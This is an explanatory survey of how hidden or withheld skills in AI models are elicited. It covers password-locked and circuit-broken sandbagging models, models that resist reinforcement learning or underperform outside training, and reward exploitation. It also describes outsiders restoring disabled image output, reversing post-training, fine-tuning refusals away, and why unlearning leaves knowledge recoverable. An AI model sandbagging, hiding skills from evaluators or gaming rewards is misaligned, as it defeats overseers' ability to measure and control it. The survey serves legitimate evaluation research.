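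Some of these differences are in how reliably the model performs, rather than in the best it can do. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran three models on AI research tasks in three scaffolds. Each model's best score out of three attempts changed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds, but Kimi K2.7's average score changed by up to 0.055. An outsider who can make several attempts may therefore elicit the skill even with a mediocre scaffold.

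In most of these comparisons, the model could run commands in every scaffold. So they measure the benefit of a better scaffold, which is probably smaller than the benefit of restoring a tool the task requires.

### What a scaffold can't supply

A scaffold can't make up for a skill the model lacks. An Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 4.6 build a music production program, using separate agents to plan, build and test it. The work took about four hours and $124 of computing, and the resulting program could produce a short song. Claude can't hear, so the testing agent was less useful for judging the music. Another program could convert the sound into measurements of pitch and volume, much as Opus 5's program extracted shapes from pixels, but the model would still have to judge from those numbers whether the song was good.

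A weak model may also be unable to use a complex scaffold. Hu and colleagues compared a simple scaffold with OpenCode, a full-featured coding product, on software repairs. OpenCode barely helped DeepSeek-R1, helped the mid-range DeepSeek models more, and raised the strongest one's score only from 33.7% to 34.3%.

Sometimes the skill comes from the added tool rather than the model. An agent connected to a chess program can play strong chess even if the model can't, so a tester who wants to measure the model's own ability has to choose tools that don't do the task by themselves.

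Newer models need less of the scaffolding that people built for older ones. Earlier Claude models struggled with Pokémon FireRed even with extra tools, but Fable 5 finished it using only screenshots. Sonnet 4.5 needed resets that Anthropic calls "dead weight" on Opus 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best outside scaffolds raised success on SWE-bench by almost 40% over a minimal scaffold in late 2024, and that the gap then appeared to narrow. The institute couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less useful or the test had become too easy.

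On harder work, though, stronger models sometimes gain more. Among the Claude models, Opus gained the most from scaffolds on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. When Hu and colleagues asked models to write whole programs, only the newest ones consistently benefited from OpenCode, which raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7. A developer who disables tools may therefore withhold more from users of a strong model than from users of a weak one.

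Good results in a scaffold don't show that the developer trained the model for that kind of work. Anthropic didn't deliberately train Opus 5 for cybersecurity, yet the model came close to Mythos 5 at finding software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic attributes to Opus 5's greater general ability. The company also reported that Mythos-class models beat specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy, although it hadn't explicitly trained them for that task. Opus 5 may likewise have solved the drawing task by combining general skills, without any training in reading drawings from raw pixels.

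## How much of a deliberately hidden skill does fine-tuning recover?

Fine-tuning can bring out skills that prompts and scaffolds don't. Greenblatt and colleagues tested it on their password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password. On most of their tasks, fine-tuning restored nearly all of the hidden performance, and one correct example was often enough to restore most of it. Later teams built stronger locks, and fine-tuning recovered much less performance from models with some of these locks.

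Greenblatt and colleagues compare a hypothetical developer that hides a skill but keeps using it privately to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' emissions from inspectors. An earlier Alignment Forum post, *password locked models a stress case for capabilities*, argued that API access isn't enough to evaluate a model from a company that is gaming the rules, even if the company itself uses the same API.

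### How the password lock works

The method needs two sources of answers, which the paper calls policies. A strong policy gives good answers and a weak policy gives poor ones. The researchers train one model to switch between them:

1. They fine-tune a capable model to do the task as well as possible. This is the strong policy.
2. They fine-tune a much smaller model to imitate the strong policy. It is still bad at the task, but it makes a real attempt. This is the weak policy.
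3. They build a training set D that pairs each problem x with two answers: D = {(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the capable model on D, which produces the locked model.
5. They try to restore the strong answers without using the password, and compare the result with the score the password gives.

The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Four-fifths of the weak examples contained a wrong password, such as a remark about catching a swordfish, so the model had to learn the actual password rather than react to any sentence that seemed out of place.

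The team used four main tasks. The numbers after the model names are billions of parameters.

| Task | Problems | Model with the hidden skill | Weak model it imitates | Demonstrations used for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Solutions by GPT-4 |
| Solving math problems | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B | Solutions by GPT-4 |
| Explaining the mistake in a piece of code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Explanations by GPT-4 |
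| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | Correct answers |

For MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, the correct answers also served as the strong policy. The team used different problems for locking, recovery and final scoring, so a model could not raise its score by memorizing answers.

### What demonstrations recover

On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, needed a few hundred, probably because a letter gives the model much less to learn from than a whole program or worked solution and is easier to memorize.

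The team trained the model on the single demonstration 256, 512 or 1,024 times and reported results for whichever number of repetitions gave the best average test score. This choice slightly favors the method, but it doesn't change how little information the model received about the task.

With good demonstrations, the final scores came close to the scores with the password on every task except explaining mistakes in code. For that task, reinforcement learning had made the strong policy's explanations better than the GPT-4 explanations used as demonstrations. When the team used the strong policy's explanations as demonstrations instead, the gap almost disappeared.

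Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations did not fully recover the hidden skill, even when the team used more of them. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, ended up better than Llama 7B, perhaps because they couldn't copy all its mistakes, but they often scored far below their results with the password. This matters for evaluations of the strongest models, where better demonstrations may not exist. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which weakens the conclusion that the skills were missing.

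The team also found a flaw in how it had locked the models. Fine-tuning on the weak policy's own answers slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks, even though those answers should have taught the models nothing useful. This effect explains at most a fraction of the main results.

### Unlocking one subject often unlocks others

An outsider may have good demonstrations for only part of a hidden skill. To test whether that is enough, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from one subject and measured their scores on the others. In math, demonstrations from one branch or difficulty level worked as well as demonstrations from all of them. On MMLU, the results varied by subject. Recovery also carried over between code and math in a model locked on both.

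The team then gave each subject its own password and trained the models to perform badly when the prompt contained another subject's password. Unlocking spread between subjects about as well as before. However, these locks worked less well, since the models did somewhat better without the right password and somewhat worse with it.

The model also underperformed on a subject that the team had left out of the locking data, and demonstrations from that subject were no more effective than usual. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by contrast, demonstrations restored the hidden performance only when they came from a test on which the model was underperforming.

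Neither hiding the skill nor recovering it required a literal password. In one variation, the model solved math problems well in English but badly in Spanish with a different notation. Fine-tuning on a few correct Spanish solutions was enough to restore its performance in Spanish.

### Rewards work only if the model sometimes succeeds

If nobody can write good demonstrations but a program can check answers, an outsider can try reinforcement learning. One of the methods Greenblatt and colleagues used, expert iteration, works as follows:

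1. The locked model answers 640 problems without the password.
2. A program marks each answer right or wrong and keeps the best 64.
3. The team fine-tunes the model on those 64 answers.
4. The improved model answers another 640 problems, and the process repeats for 50 rounds.

In another method, the model wrote two answers to each problem, and training made it more likely to write answers like the better one. The team repeated this for 12 rounds.

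Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining mistakes. They did worse on math, because a model imitating Pythia 1B almost never solves a problem. They failed when the locked model produced random tokens.

The model's starting accuracy matters a lot. If one answer in 100 is right, the first round yields about six right answers, and training on them makes right answers more common in the next round. If one in 100,000 is right, all 50 rounds together would probably yield none.

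Fine-tuning a model on a few mediocre demonstrations before reinforcement learning can make it succeed often enough for the rewards to work. Greenblatt and colleagues found that combining the two methods often reached high scores in fewer steps. Ryd and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, tested the same combination on math, graduate-level science and competitive programming, with supervisors too weak to check the answers fully. It reliably restored performance in models trained to underperform.

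Neither rewards nor demonstrations were reliable alone. According to a summary from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, rewards without demonstrations almost always led the models to exploit mistakes in the grading. Demonstrations without rewards were not enough when the supervisor was much weaker than the model. Combining the two failed when models could tell training from ordinary use, because those models did well in training and went back to underperforming afterward.

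### Why so little training is enough

Because one demonstration can't teach a model to program, the locking probably left that ability almost intact, and the demonstration only had to change when the model used it.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses experiments on very small models with exactly known skills to argue that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a skill the model learned in pretraining. If C is the old skill and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(C(x)) for an input x, and C stays intact.

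In the main experiment, researchers trained a model to count how often the letter *a* appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could give the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. This method correctly gives 3 for *aabbb*, but it gives 4 for *aaabbb*, which has only three *b*'s.

Models that had rarely had to count *b* in pretraining learned this shortcut. Jain and colleagues checked what had happened to the old skill in several ways:

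- They removed 5 to 15 neurons, the network's basic units. The model went back to counting *a* and got worse at the new task.
- They trained a simple detector on the numbers passing through the network. It could still read off the count of *a*.
- They fine-tuned the model to count *a* again. It reached perfect accuracy in about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that had originally learned to count *b* needed about 4,500 and a larger learning rate, meaning bigger adjustments at each step.

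These results depended on gentle fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with a larger learning rate and no shortcut in the data did change the model's underlying computation. The thin-layer account therefore describes what fine-tuning usually does, but it is still unclear whether harsher training could remove a skill permanently.

The same team tested the idea on language models that write children's stories. They trained models to include plot twists, fine-tuned them to leave twists out, and then fine-tuned them to include twists again. After 30 steps of the second fine-tuning, between 44% and 88% of the stories had twists. A control model pretrained on stories without twists reached 31%.

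That comparison overstates the difference, because most of the fine-tuned models had never fully stopped writing twists. The share had fallen to 12%, the control model's starting point, in only two of the six. Those two reached 44% and 56% after 30 steps. After 300 steps they were at 81% and 69%, while the control model was at 44%. The old skill did return faster, but the control model caught up by 3,000 steps.

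Newer work on much larger models also supports the thin-layer account, but only indirectly, because it tested habits rather than skills. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers limited how many of the adjustable parameters fine-tuning could change. Google's Gemma 3 27B already had a hidden tendency to express distress, and training 5% of those parameters brought it out about as strongly as training all of them. Teaching Gemma to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in almost every sentence, took at least 25%.

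Greenblatt and colleagues had also added their password locks by fine-tuning, so on this account the locks might have been thin layers that were unusually easy to remove. To check, the team trained small models from scratch to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Each model had to apply all the functions correctly when given the password, and skip half of the 32 functions it knew when the password was missing. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned all the functions first and acquired the lock later. But it still took only a small number of demonstrations, so thin layers can't fully explain why the locks were easy to remove.

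In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) looked inside locked models. In the model they examined most closely, they moved one internal value from its locked setting toward its unlocked setting. Accuracy stayed low, then rose sharply once the value passed a threshold. An adjustment derived from grade-school science questions also restored hidden answers in other subjects. The lock therefore seems to be a general signal to withhold ability, whatever the subject, which may explain why unlocking spreads. However, the adjustment did not carry over from a lock made by prompting to one made by fine-tuning.

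### What happens when the lock is harder

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of recovering hidden skills and added a harder lock called circuit breaking. It starts with an ordinary password lock, then trains the model further so that, without the password, the numbers passing through its middle layers move far from their usual values. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) explains that this is harder to undo because the disruption happens again at each of those layers and builds up, so correcting one layer isn't enough.

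*The Elicitation Game* found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden skills but that activation steering failed. Activation steering changes the numbers passing through a model while it runs, but not its weights. Only fine-tuning worked for writing code, so Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it.

Later studies measure success as the share of the gap that a technique closes:

recovery = (score after the attempt − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score).

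If a locked model scores 20% without the password and 80% with it, and fine-tuning raises the locked score to 68%, then fine-tuning has recovered 48 of the 60 hidden points, or 80%. Recovery exceeds 100% if the fine-tuned model scores higher than the original does with the password.

Le and colleagues tested eleven password-locked models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance. Adding random noise to the weights, which some researchers had proposed as a way to disrupt a lock, recovered at most 3%. A more precise form of activation steering recovered 94% to 101%, which contradicts the earlier conclusion about steering on this kind of task. But this form of steering needs a few honest answers from the model, which the team obtained by using the password. Without the password, it recovered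 only about 28% in a test on one small model.

The results were different when Le and colleagues rebuilt that lock with circuit breaking on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Neither steering nor fine-tuning recovered more than 19% of the gap. The model still had the skill, since it scored within four points of its original level when given the password. But Tan and colleagues restored full performance in three larger circuit-broken models, using a method that starts from the model's internal response to the password.

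The kind of test also affects how successful a technique appears. On one of the circuit-broken models from *The Elicitation Game*, steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues scored only which answer letter the model chose. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the real recovery was 35%.

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared more techniques on four locked models from *The Elicitation Game*. The researchers looked at attention heads, which combine information from different places in the text. When a model underperforms, the activity of some heads becomes less closely linked to that of the heads they usually work with. The researchers found these heads without using the password, then trained a small number of new parameters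 on them and left the rest of the model unchanged.

The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 25%. The locked models had learned to answer wrongly, so they can score below that. Each kind of fine-tuning used four demonstrations.

| Technique | Password lock, base model | Password lock, chat model | Circuit breaking, base model | Circuit breaking, chat model |
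|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting (better of two methods) | 57.8% | 51.4% | 60.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did poorly on the two password locks, where prompting worked better, probably because four demonstrations were too few. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions, so this result may not contradict theirs.

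Another experiment by Niyigaba and colleagues supports this explanation. They instructed Qwen3 32B to underperform on MMLU and then fine-tuned all its weights. With four demonstrations, the model averaged 63.6%, but results varied widely between runs. With 16, it averaged 73.8% and varied little, scoring slightly higher than when they trained selected heads on the same 16. Training selected heads is therefore most useful when demonstrations are scarce. The team doesn't claim to have proved that the changes in the heads cause the underperformance.

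Circuit breaking protected the chat model much better than the base model. Developers therefore can't assume that a lock hardened this way will keep a skill hidden in every model, though evaluators may need more than a few demonstrations to recover it.

### How well the results apply to other hidden skills

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why a naturally hidden skill could be harder to recover than one behind a password. Their models hide the skill according to a simple rule, while whether a real model withholds a skill might depend on the situation in complicated ways. They had also trained each model to do the task well when it saw the password, which probably made good answers easier to elicit than they would be in an ordinary model. And their weak policies had learned to imitate good answers, so reinforcement learning had some successes to reinforce.

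For these reasons, the small number of demonstrations is better evidence about deliberately suppressed skills than about skills that nobody has yet found the right prompt for. Even for deliberately suppressed skills, the number may be too optimistic, because Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to build models that resist fine-tuning. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) have since trained models that successfully resisted reinforcement learning on some biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing normally on related ones.

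All these recovery figures depend on knowing the model's score with the password. Outsiders rarely have an equivalent score for a released model whose developer has suppressed a skill, so they can't tell how much of the skill they have recovered.

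## What have outsiders recovered from released open-weight models?

Meta's Chameleon is the clearest case of outsiders restoring a skill to a released model. Meta described the full model in May 2024 and released a restricted version a month later, so outsiders knew which skill was missing and could compare their results with Meta's description, much as researchers can compare theirs with the original skill in password-locked models.

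### A model that could see but not draw

The full Chameleon reads and produces text and images in any order. Meta trained two sizes, with 7 and 34 billion parameters. Training used 4.4 trillion tokens and more than 5 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, according to RTTNews' *Meta to launch Chameleon multi-modal LLM*. The Decoder's *Meta's Chameleon AI model blends text and images* reported that human raters preferred the larger model's mixed text-and-image answers to those of Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4V.

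The version Meta released in June still accepted pictures but replied only in text. Meta had also raised its safety level, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just dropped an open source GPT-4o style model*.

Chameleon generates images much as it generates text, predicting image and text tokens one at a time. According to *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024), the model produces 1,024 image tokens, and a separate decoder turns them into a picture.

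### Why changing the output layer was enough

At each step, Chameleon's layers produce a list of numbers, h, that represents what should come next. The output layer compares h with a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. If wᵢ is the row for token i, the probability of choosing that token is

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h),

where wᵢ · h means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Suppose h calls for a patch of blue sky. Normally the rows for sky-blue tokens match h best, so those tokens get the highest probabilities. If those rows are full of noise, the model picks the wrong token even though h is right.

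That seems to be what happened to the public Chameleon. Researchers at the Generative AI Research Lab in Shanghai noticed that it described pictures well, so the layers before the output layer had to be working. Their follow-up article in ICLR Blogposts, *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models*, reports that the output layer's values for image tokens looked "as if noise has been added". The weights alone don't show how the noise got there.

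Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) created Anole by training only the rows for image tokens and freezing the rest of the 7-billion-parameter model. In *ANOLE*, they report that this took 5,859 images, fewer than 40 million trained parameters and about 30 minutes on eight A100 chips. The parameter count is consistent with the model's dimensions. Each of the 8,194 image-token rows has 4,096 weights, the length of h in a model of this size and design, for a total of about 33.6 million weights, or half a percent of the model.

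Half an hour on eight chips is four chip-hours, less than a millionth of what Meta used to train the model's two sizes. The images came to about 6 million tokens, or one for about every 700,000 in Meta's dataset. That is too little compute and data to train a model to generate images from scratch, so Meta had removed or damaged the last step of image generation and left the rest of the ability in the weights.

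At first, fine-tuning all the weights with the same settings made the model produce only striped images, probably because the training disturbed layers that had been working.

An even smaller experiment gives stronger evidence that the skill was already there. The team started again from the public Chameleon and trained the output layer on four photographs of faces. The model could then draw camels, dogs, wine glasses and valleys, none of which were in the photographs. Four pictures contain at most 4,096 image tokens, so at least half of the 8,194 rows had no correct example in the training data. Either some of the original values had survived under the noise, or the model could draw recognizable objects using only half of those rows.

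### How good the pictures were

Chern and colleagues judged Anole by looking at examples and reported no benchmark scores. Their examples include a steaming cup of coffee beside a croissant, dinosaurs walking through Times Square and an illustrated recipe for cooking eggs. The pictures are attractive and mostly match the requests, but the team chose which ones to show.

The follow-up article describes the failures more openly. A version trained on 30,000 images was no better than the original. When asked for a city street at night with pedestrians, it left out the pedestrians. Adding 100,000 images from a collection made with the image generator Midjourney improved faces and waterfalls, but the model still left out parts of requests, such as a person holding a guitar. It also remained weak at some subjects in the new training images. The researchers concluded that training the output layer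 could bring out what the model had already learned but add little to it.

To go further, the team had to train all the weights, using a different measure of error that compared whole pictures. The 7-billion-parameter model then scored above 0.39 on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain what the prompt asked for. The team describes this as comparable to Meta's unreleased model of the same size. That is unusually good evidence that outsiders reached the original level, but the longer training could have taught the model something new, so the score doesn't show how much of the ability came from Meta's training.

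The method also worked on the larger Chameleon, which scored about 10% higher than the smaller one after the same output-layer training. A second group, PKU-Alignment, also restored image output with *AA chameleon 7b base*. In *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025), others used Anole as the starting point for a model that generates images as part of its reasoning.

Chern and colleagues warned that they had not done safety training on Anole's image output, a step Meta might have taken for an official release.

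### What the license forbade

Meta's *Chameleon Research License* (2024) allowed users to modify Chameleon for noncommercial research but barred any attempt "to enable functionality disabled by Meta". The clause doesn't mention images, but it appears to cover restoring image output. Chern and colleagues released Anole under the same license and thanked the Chameleon team.

Meta can end the license of anyone who breaks its terms, who must then delete the model. This may deter a company with lawyers and customers, but it doesn't make the change any harder.

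### Turning a reasoning model back into a text predictor

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The models' license, unlike Meta's, let people alter them and use them commercially. OpenAI had trained both to reason step by step, follow instructions and refuse some requests. It did not release the base models as they were before this post-training.

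Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who also worked at Meta, published gpt-oss-20b-base. He had fine-tuned the smaller model on ordinary web text using an add-on called a LoRA adapter. Morris, writing as jxm in *gpt-oss-20b-base*, says the adapter has 60 million parameters, or 0.3% of the model's 21 billion.

The altered model continues text instead of answering it. Given "What is the capital of France?", it produced more quiz questions, about the president of Peru and the largest country in Africa, and never mentioned Paris. A base model trained on web pages might well do the same, since questions on web pages often appear in lists. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the altered model also complied with some requests that OpenAI's version refuses.

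### Original or imitation?

Morris announced that he had "basically reversed" the alignment part of the model's training. After questions and criticism on X, he clarified that he was claiming to have recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", not its weights. The distribution is the set of probabilities the model gives to each possible next token.

The distinction matters because different weights can produce the same probabilities. Let p(y | x) be the probability that OpenAI's base model gives to token y after text x, and let q(y | x) be the probability from Morris's model. One standard measure of the error is

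D = average over x of Σᵧ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)].

D is zero if the two models always give the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. But calculating D requires p, and only OpenAI has the base model needed to compute p. Morris could therefore show that his model writes like a base model, but not how closely it matches OpenAI's.

The adapter's small size is part of the evidence that Morris recovered the model's old behavior. He reasoned that if most of the pretrained knowledge was still in the weights, a tiny adjustment should bring that behavior back. He also chose training text to resemble the original pretraining data, so that the model wouldn't have to learn anything new. His result fits Jain and colleagues' account of fine-tuning as a thin wrapper over older skills.

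The model's recall of copyrighted books is better evidence. In short tests, it reproduced passages from three of six books word for word. A small adapter trained on a sample of web pages is unlikely to have supplied those passages, so they were probably already in OpenAI's weights and survived post-training. The tests don't show that the model's probabilities are right in general.

There is also a good argument that Morris trained an imitation of the base model rather than recovering the original. Fine-tuning almost any capable model on web text will make it write more like a web page, whatever its base model was like. Some critics thought OpenAI had trained gpt-oss heavily on synthetic text (text written by other models). If that was true of its pretraining, the real base model may have written less like a web page than Morris's version does.

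Morris's model also kept some of the behavior he was trying to remove. It sometimes acted like a polite assistant when a prompt looked like a conversation, and it could still reason in OpenAI's chat format, though less well. So the adapter mostly changed when the trained behavior appears rather than erasing it. It is therefore too strong to say that Morris recovered the base model, but saying that he only taught the model to imitate one doesn't account for the book passages. His own wording is about right, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell how large "some error" is.

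### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous an outsider could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, by fine-tuning it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had strong technical skills, specialized data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the model to stop refusing, then to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods and gave the model tools such as a web browser.

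OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered models reached the level it calls "High", which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also compared the altered models with its own o3, which it had judged to be below High, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing questions it could already answer and partly because of better biology skills and use of the browser. The model still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and trailed it on the others.

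The hacking scores barely changed. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it got hints. Training on a stronger model's successful solutions and choosing among several actions at each step didn't help much either. This is what one would expect if the model lacked the skill and the fine-tuning wasn't enough to teach it.

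OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss-120b. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and cut several general biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the same cuts to its biology data. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may therefore not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology. They didn't try it, and they say that putting the filtered documents back might raise the scores further.

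The result is a lower bound on what fine-tuning can do, even though OpenAI designed the test to find the worst case. The team had fairly little training data and used simple scaffolds, and OpenAI was evaluating a product it wanted to release. But few outsiders in 2025 could have matched its training methods. The test gives good evidence that typical attackers would not have reached High with the methods of the time, and weaker evidence about what a government or rival laboratory could do later.

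### Why the three results differ

| Model | What the developer had trained in | What the release withheld | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Reading and producing text and images | Image output | Image output, at first poor at following instructions, later near the level of Meta's unreleased model |
| gpt-oss-20b | Text prediction, followed by reasoning, instruction-following and refusals | The base model and its free-running style of writing | A similar style and some memorized text, but with traces of the assistant |
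| gpt-oss-120b | General science, coding and tool use, with hazardous biology filtered out of pretraining | Answers to dangerous requests | Those answers; training also raised biology scores but barely changed hacking scores |

Meta had already trained Chameleon to generate images, while gpt-oss mostly lacked the hacking skills that OpenAI tested for. The amount of fine-tuning doesn't explain the difference in results, since OpenAI put far more expertise into its hacking experiment than the Anole team put into four photographs of faces, and got much less out of it.

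OpenAI's result also isn't a failed recovery, because nobody had shown that gpt-oss could hack at the High level. OpenAI's staff were looking for the most that fine-tuning could achieve. Anole would have been a failed recovery if it hadn't worked, since Meta had already shown that Chameleon could generate images.

### Missing parts in 2026

Two releases from 2026 left out a whole component. Google trained its Gemma 4 models with an extra component that predicts several tokens ahead. The main model checks these predictions together, which is faster than producing tokens one at a time. Google left this component out of the weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, but included it in a version for phones. In *Gemma 4 MTP*, a user posting as shadowlilac asked why. A reply on Google's behalf confirmed that the omission was intentional and said it kept the model compatible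 with existing software.

Outsiders then copied the part from the phone version of one of the smaller models. Google had compressed it to fit on phones, which made the copy less accurate. In *gemma-4-E4B-mtp-drafter*, lainlives reports that the main model accepted only 35% of the copy's first guesses. With the simple software used in the test, each round produced an average of 1.35 tokens but required at least two runs of the main model. The recovered part therefore slowed the model down, from one token per run to about 0.7.

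Ars Technica's *Google's Gemma 4 AI models get 3x speed boost* (2026) reported that Google released official versions of the missing part in early May. These made Gemma up to three times faster, according to The Decoder's *Google speeds up Gemma 4 threefold with multi-token prediction*. The missing part affected only speed, because the main model still determines which tokens are accepted.

Mistral's speech model Voxtral TTS can imitate a voice from a short recording, but Mistral left the encoder that processes the recording out of the public weights, as vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* notes. Users get 20 preset voices instead. Towards Data Science's *A guide to voice cloning on Voxtral with a missing encoder* reports that an outsider still achieved approximate cloning, using about an hour of computing for eight seconds of audio.

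A model may lack an output because it never learned to produce it, rather than because the developer disabled it. Meta's Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from August 2026, also takes in images and replies in text. But it reads images through a separate encoder and has a decoder built for text, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Chameleon had learned to predict image tokens as well as read them, but nothing in Muse Glimmer's published design suggests that it learned to predict them.

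## Can a developer remove a skill so that it does not come back?

Developers don't yet have a reliable way to remove a skill from a finished model. Training a model to forget usually leaves the knowledge in the weights, and fine-tuning can bring it back. Some researchers have tried to make models resist fine-tuning, but most of these defenses failed when outsiders tested them. Leaving material out of the training data has a more lasting effect, though researchers have shown this mainly for specialized facts in fairly small models.

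| Approach | When the developer does it | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | After training | Raises the model's error on chosen material | The model may keep the knowledge and stop showing it |
| Tamper-resistant training | After training | Prepares the model for fine-tuning attacks | An outsider may fine-tune it in a way the developer didn't prepare for |
| Data filtering | Before training | Keeps the model from reading the material | Someone can supply the missing facts later |

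### Unlearning after training

The surest way to make a model forget something is to take it out of the training data and train again from the start, but that repeats the most expensive part of development. Unlearning is a cheaper substitute. The developer starts with a finished model and two sets of text: a forget set of material the model should lose and a retain set of material it should keep. A common method called gradient difference then trains the model to minimize

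L = −L_forget + α · L_retain,

where L_forget and L_retain are the model's errors on the two sets, and α controls how much the retain set counts. Because of the minus sign, training pushes up the error on the forget set while keeping the error on the retain set low.

This formula measures only the model's output, so training can reduce L either by removing a fact from the model or by teaching the model not to state it. Hiding the fact may take a much smaller change to the weights than removing it, as it did in the password-locked models.

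In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested gradient difference and two other methods to tell the two outcomes apart. One of the other two, RMU, disrupts the numbers passing through some of the model's layers when the model processes material from the forget set, much as circuit breaking does. The other trains the model on wrong answers.

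They define removal strictly. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterward. The information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In that case, even someone who could read everything in the weights would do no better on this question than by tossing a coin.

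Since nobody can read a model's weights that well, Deeb and Roger estimated what was left by fine-tuning:

1. They collected facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided them into five groups of 157.
2. They applied unlearning to all five groups.
3. They fine-tuned the model on four of the groups, 628 facts in all.
4. They tested it on the fifth group, which the fine-tuning had not included.

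Training the model on four groups of facts should not help recover the fifth if unlearning had erased them all. But if unlearning had trained the model not to state the facts, training on some might bring back the rest, just as unlocking one subject in a password-locked model often unlocked others.

The facts came back. For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, accuracy on the fifth group returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same fine-tuning. This held for historical dates, general knowledge and questions related to hazardous subjects, and for all three methods, each set so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. The team unlearned the facts as plain sentences and tested them as multiple-choice questions, so the results don't depend on the model having seen the same wording.

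The 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing among four choices already gives 25%. If the original model scored 70%, for example, 88% recovery would mean a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the way from 25% to 70%. The team also reported the best result from several learning rates and stopping points. Even so, most of the knowledge had clearly stayed in the weights.

Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. The team increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, which made the model useless, but fine-tuning still restored much of its accuracy on the historical dates.

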